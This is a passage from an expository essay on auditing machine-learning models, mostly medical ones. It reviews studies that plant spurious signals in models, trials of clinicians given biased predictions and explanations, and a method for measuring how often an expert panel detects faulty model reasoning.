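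A calculation that extends one of their examples shows how easily a false pattern can arise. Suppose faces vary in 1,000 yes-or-no features, each present in half of people, and only one affects the judge. Someone who compares one jailed defendant with one released defendant will find about 500 differences, nearly all irrelevant. Across five such pairs, each irrelevant feature has a 2 × (1/4)⁵ chance of matching the outcomes perfectly, so about two will. An expert who studies a few striking cases can therefore find a false pattern that fits all of them. Morphs reduce this risk because they leave most irrelevant features unchanged.

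Blind naming helps, as it did when dermatologists annotated altered skin images, but even people who work independently share stereotypes and may all mention tidiness whenever two faces differ. Auditors can check for this by mixing in control patterns, such as morphs in random directions or patterns from a model trained on shuffled labels. If viewers call these "well-groomed" as often as the real ones, the name reflects the viewers' stereotypes rather than what the model found. As another safeguard, Ludwig and Mullainathan had separate raters score grooming in real mug shots. A stereotype alone would not make those scores correlate with the network's predictions.

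A control would be useful in the Alzheimer's report. Goodfire looked up the genes near the regions it selected and found some with a known or plausible link to the disease. But the team had chosen all 354 regions it selected from because they differ between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's, so genes near almost any of them might look relevant. A geneticist could review a mix of genes near the selected regions and genes near the others without knowing which were which, much as biologists reviewed gene pairs in the heart-muscle study.

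Passing a test on new data is usually much stronger evidence that a pattern is real than a convincing explanation from experts. In a made-up example, suppose 10% of a model's surprising patterns are real, and experts find a convincing mechanism for 90% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones. Finding a convincing mechanism then raises the chance that a pattern is real from 10% to only 11%. If 80% of real patterns and 5% of false ones pass a test on new data, passing raises the chance from 10% to 64%. The 5% figure holds only if the new data do not share the old data's faults.

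A hypothesis from one person's imagination can still be right, and it can be useful as long as someone tests it. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of Don Swanson, who proposed in the 1980s that magnesium affects migraine and that fish oil may relieve Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder.

Requiring a name also has a drawback. As Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge, a procedure that depends on people to name its findings cannot produce a concept that people do not yet understand. The knee network may have detected something real that radiologists have no word for. Auditors who find such a pattern can record it in the expert reference as unexplained, with the evidence that it is predictive. A hospital might even use the score if it held up in a trial, but the auditors should not name the pattern just to fill in the entry.

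## How often experts detect faulty reasoning

Auditors can report the faults they found but not how many they missed, because nobody had a full list of what was wrong with the model. Experimenters can get around this by deliberately planting a fault in a model and checking whether reviewers notice it.

Experiments that measure how often experts detect a model's faulty reasoning seem to be rare. More often, researchers show doctors a model's prediction for one patient, with or without an explanation, and measure whether the diagnosis improves. That requires a different skill from auditing, because the doctor has a few minutes to decide about a patient, while an auditor may have weeks to judge the model itself. A doctor can overrule a bad prediction without suspecting that the model routinely makes the same mistake. These trials therefore can't be used to estimate a detection rate for audits,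 but they show how people react to a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation, which an auditor's reviewers may also encounter.

### Planting a signal and checking that the model uses it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and name dog breeds. They planted a fault by adding a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children who had not reached puberty had the tag.

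A network may ignore a planted signal, so the team needed proof that it had not. Their spurious score is

P(the network predicts class j with the signal added | it did not predict j without it),

where j is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns none of 200 untagged X-rays to the pre-puberty class, and 180 of them switch to that class when the researchers paste in the tag. The score is 0.9. The team called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

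With faulty and sound networks in hand, they compared heat maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Comparison | A useful method would score | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
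|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: the faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a map that highlights only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal: maps from the faulty and sound networks, on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: maps from the faulty and sound networks, on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The first row is fairly encouraging. If a reviewer suspects the tag and looks at tagged images, the maps do highlight it. The false-alarm row spoils this, because the sound network's maps look moderately like the faulty one's even though the sound network ignores the tag. The dog photographs gave a starker result. For plain gradients, the faulty network's maps matched "only the tag" at 0.71 and the sound network's at 0.76. A reviewer who rejected models for highlighting the tag would have had slightly more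 reason to reject the sound one. (Some of this similarity may come from large blank areas that the maps share.)

The row for unknown signals is harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the team's own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ on untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these maps would not alert anyone. They are probably right, because a reviewer has only one model and no sound version to compare it with, but the scores do not measure this.

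The heat maps failed to detect blur even when it was a known signal, scoring 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays. TCAV, which tests whether a model uses a supplied concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but did poorly on blur. When the team supplied only regions of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist, TCAV's scores did not separate faulty from sound networks. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

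The team also ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. A reviewer can catch the tag this way only by picking a tagged image and noticing that its most influential training images are also tagged. One common quality check is the share of those influential images that belong to the right class. This share was higher in the faulty networks, so a reviewer who relied on it would have been more confident in the worse model.

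### Two hundred reviewers, half of them without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to act as reviewers of a dog-breed model. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

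| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. Heat maps and TCAV helped somewhat, lowering ratings by one point, but only to a neutral 3. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores rated the model below the midpoint. The warning did not change the median rating for heat maps, which is surprising given how well the maps highlighted a known tag.

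The medians don't give a detection rate. A median of 3 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that 45% of the group saw the fault and firmly rejected the model while the rest did not. The participants also weren't specialists. A radiologist would know at once that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age, but she might be so used to tags that she no longer notices them. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

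### Whether the information is there at all

Reviewers could miss an unknown signal because the explanation contains no trace of it or because they cannot recognise the trace. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human reviewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

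Heat maps and influential training images scored best. They scored highest on images from the affected class without the signal, which are the images a reviewer would see if nobody had thought of the signal. Scores fell sharply when the signal was faint noise over the whole picture instead of a square or stripe. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious signals, but in a form that people frequently cannot see.

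This fits the weak similarity scores in the earlier study, but the classifier had a large advantage. It learned from 140 labelled networks, and the planted signal was the same in training and testing. A reviewer of a hospital's X-ray model would not have 70 faulty copies to study. The experiment shows that the planted signal leaves a trace, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise the trace of a signal they had not seen before. It also suggests that reviewers might improve with practice on labelled examples.

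### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the clinical trial closest to a planted-fault study. In it, 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biases was to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

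The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%. With one, it changed as follows:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased predictions highlighted parts of the film that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which was a clue that the model's reasoning was faulty. Showing the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had a useful effect or none. But the clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to judge the model, and with only three biased cases they had little chance to notice a pattern.

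Other trials provide less evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with a model's predictions (87.7%), then with heat maps as well (88.5%). The last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a trial that included only cases where the model's advice was correct, a limit its authors acknowledge. Improved accuracy in such a trial doesn't show whether people catch errors.

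### Doctors who trusted the explanation they agreed with

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people respond more to an explanation's faithfulness or to its match with what they already know. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays of pneumonia or a collapsed lung, paired with mock explanations. Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area, and had a very high or very low faithfulness score. Participants had learned beforehand what the score meant, and knew that each image involved a different model with 97% accuracy. They rated whether they would recommend each model on a scale from −2 to 2.

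For the 17 doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly, the average effects on trust were:

| Change in the explanation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, high faithfulness | +1.81 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, low faithfulness | +1.11 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, relevant area | +0.82 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, irrelevant area | +0.11 |

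Only the first two effects were statistically significant after correction for 36 tests. The first reflects good judgement, since a faithful map of an irrelevant area is evidence of a bad model. The second is worrying because a very low score meant that the map revealed almost nothing about the model, yet the doctors' trust still moved by more than a point depending on what the map highlighted. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more "than any F value stats", where F is the faithfulness score.

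Han and colleagues call this a bias of experts, and conclude that lay people go by faithfulness instead. The first claim is better supported. On the X-rays, neither quality had a clear effect on the students. Faithfulness had a significant effect only on doctors judging the sex of butterflies without instruction. When both groups received a short lesson in telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, the students responded to the highlighted area about as strongly as the doctors did, so a few minutes of instruction seems to be enough to produce the bias.

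The explanations were drawings and the groups were small, so the exact effect sizes matter little. In an audit, printing a faithfulness score beside an explanation may not protect the reviewers. It would be safer for technical staff to withhold any explanation that fails their checks.

### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting a model's diagnosis. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. The team chose the images so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants' accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

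| What accompanied the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Judged by the last column, written explanations were the best. But they made people follow the model more in both directions, and they came out ahead overall because the model was usually right. Compared with giving only the confidence, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the advantage would vanish once the model's accuracy fell to

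6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%.

So a trial with an accurate model can make an explanation look helpful even if it leaves people *worse* at noticing errors.

An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a separate language model, wrote explanations to fit them. The explanations could therefore sound plausible, but they could hardly reflect how the classifier had reached its predictions. They rarely invented features. In one case the classifier had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text correctly described the mole as asymmetric. Readers could see the asymmetry in the picture, which is probably why the text was so convincing. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the prediction was right, the public trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, even if the dermatologists had rated the text as poor.

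In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in a photograph, without a list of options. The model's wrong predictions changed their accuracy by only 0 to 2 points, so Xu and colleagues report that the physicians resisted its errors. But the physicians got just 11.5% of diagnoses right without help, so they had little accuracy to lose even if they followed the model. On the same task, 320 medical students depended on the model more than the physicians did. This comparison is better evidence, and it suggests expertise helps, though it doesn't show how much.

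Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and half saw the model's first. Some physicians were correct only on images where the model was also correct. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who fit this pattern was 19 percentage points higher when the model's diagnosis came first. That difference is about four people, since each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had about 19 physicians. The order made no difference to final accuracy, but the gap is a further, if weak, reason to record the expert reference first.

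### Does the format help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment published in 2026. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. Some had no help, and the others had advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

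Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. But the format also affected GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with a plain diagnosis, and 65% for the first item when it gave a list.

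Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. Its effect was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second test drops the cases where advice made the most difference.

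For an audit, it is more useful to look at how often the radiologists followed advice that was wrong in both its diagnosis and its explanation:

| Format | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was far safer than the list but no better than a plain diagnosis, and the figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from only four cases. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation was faulty, the radiologists still followed the advice 94.0% of the time. This was good for the patients, but an auditor couldn't detect the faulty reasoning from the radiologists' decisions and would have to ask about it separately.

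### The false-reassurance argument and the reply

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on explanations for individual patients in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map does not show what the model detected, so the doctor has to guess, and she will tend to assume it detected what she would have looked for. The map may also be wrong about a particular patient, and she cannot check. She therefore ends up more confident without having learned anything reliable. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly, both on the developer's data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations.

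Much of the evidence above supports them. The heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions, written reasons led the public further into error, and doctors' trust depended on explanations they had reason to ignore. Ghassemi also co-authored the dermatology experiments, so those are not fully independent support. The radiology experiment is the main evidence against them, but it is weaker than its headline figure suggests.

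Explanations can still be useful in an audit even if they fail in clinical use. Auditors can read hundreds of them, run faithfulness checks first, and treat anything odd as a lead to test on data, as DeGrave and colleagues did with pink lighting. A false lead wastes some of their time, whereas a misled doctor may harm a patient. Explanations can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss, such as the asthma rule.

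I find no experiment that tests this reply directly.

An ideal study of how often experts detect faulty reasoning would give specialists several weeks, a set of faulty and sound models, and freedom to run their own tests. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest, but its evidence that reviewers can find faults is limited to cases where they already suspect the right signal. Successful audits, such as the one that uncovered miscoded coma scores, prove that experts can find faults nobody had suspected. But failed audits rarely get published, so we can't tell from the successes how often experts find such faults.

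The argument about reassurance also applies when an audit's reviewers say that the reasoning looks sound. Someone can check a reported fault, but here the developer has only the reviewers' impression, much like the doctor with her heat map.

### What three enthusiastic experts can establish

New audit tools often come with a small expert evaluation. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that places a model's rules beside attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP to make conflicts easy to see. In a credit dataset, for instance, all three attribution methods agreed on the effect of applicants' other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

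Three specialists tried the tool on a model that compares weather simulations with cloud observations. Two were experts in visualisation and one worked with meteorological data. Each had an introduction, thought aloud while using the tool, and then rated it. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and strongly agreed that they would use it on other data. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert had more trouble than the others relating the rules to the attributions.

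This helped improve the design, because the participants wanted to compare the three predicted classes side by side and the team added a tab for that. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call the study formative and claim only initial feedback from it. It had no planted fault and no comparison group, so "would help me avoid over-trust" is an untested prediction. Even with a planted fault, three participants would have been too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If all three had caught the fault, the true rate could still have been as low as 37%, since at that rate all three would catch it about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

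### Measuring a panel's own detection rate

Auditors can test how well their reviewers detect faults by mixing deliberately faulty models in with the real ones. For an image classifier, the developer can train some copies on data with a signal added to the images of one class, use the spurious score to confirm that these copies rely on the signal, and train sound copies for comparison. For a glass-box model, inverting one risk curve is enough. The reviewers should know that some models may be faulty, but not which ones or in what way.

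Reviewers should also have to name the fault, because a low rating doesn't show that they saw it. The false-alarm results suggest that people could reject a sound model for something it never used. The auditors then report the share of planted faults that reviewers correctly named and the share of sound models that they rejected.

Suppose a panel catches 60% of planted faults and rejects 30% of sound models, and that one real model in five has a comparable fault. If the panel passes a model, the chance that it is faulty falls only from 20% to

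0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

A developer told only that "experts reviewed the model's reasoning and found no problems" would probably have guessed a much lower figure. Estimating these rates also takes a fair number of trials. If experts catch the fault in 6 out of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%, and with 24 out of 40 it is still about 43% to 75%.

Training should include labelled explanations from faulty and sound models, with feedback after each guess. Such feedback helped the lay people who compared altered mug shots in the study of judges. Nobody has shown that this works for faults in medical models, so the auditors should also test trained reviewers on kinds of fault that were not in the training, to check whether they have learned to spot more than the faults they practised on, such as reliance on hospital tags.

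A detection rate measured on planted faults may not hold for real ones, which can be subtler. The planted set should therefore include some faults that are hard to see, such as a slight blur. If the panel misses the blur every time, showing the same maps to more reviewers is unlikely to help. The auditors would do better to blur some real images and see whether the model's predictions change.
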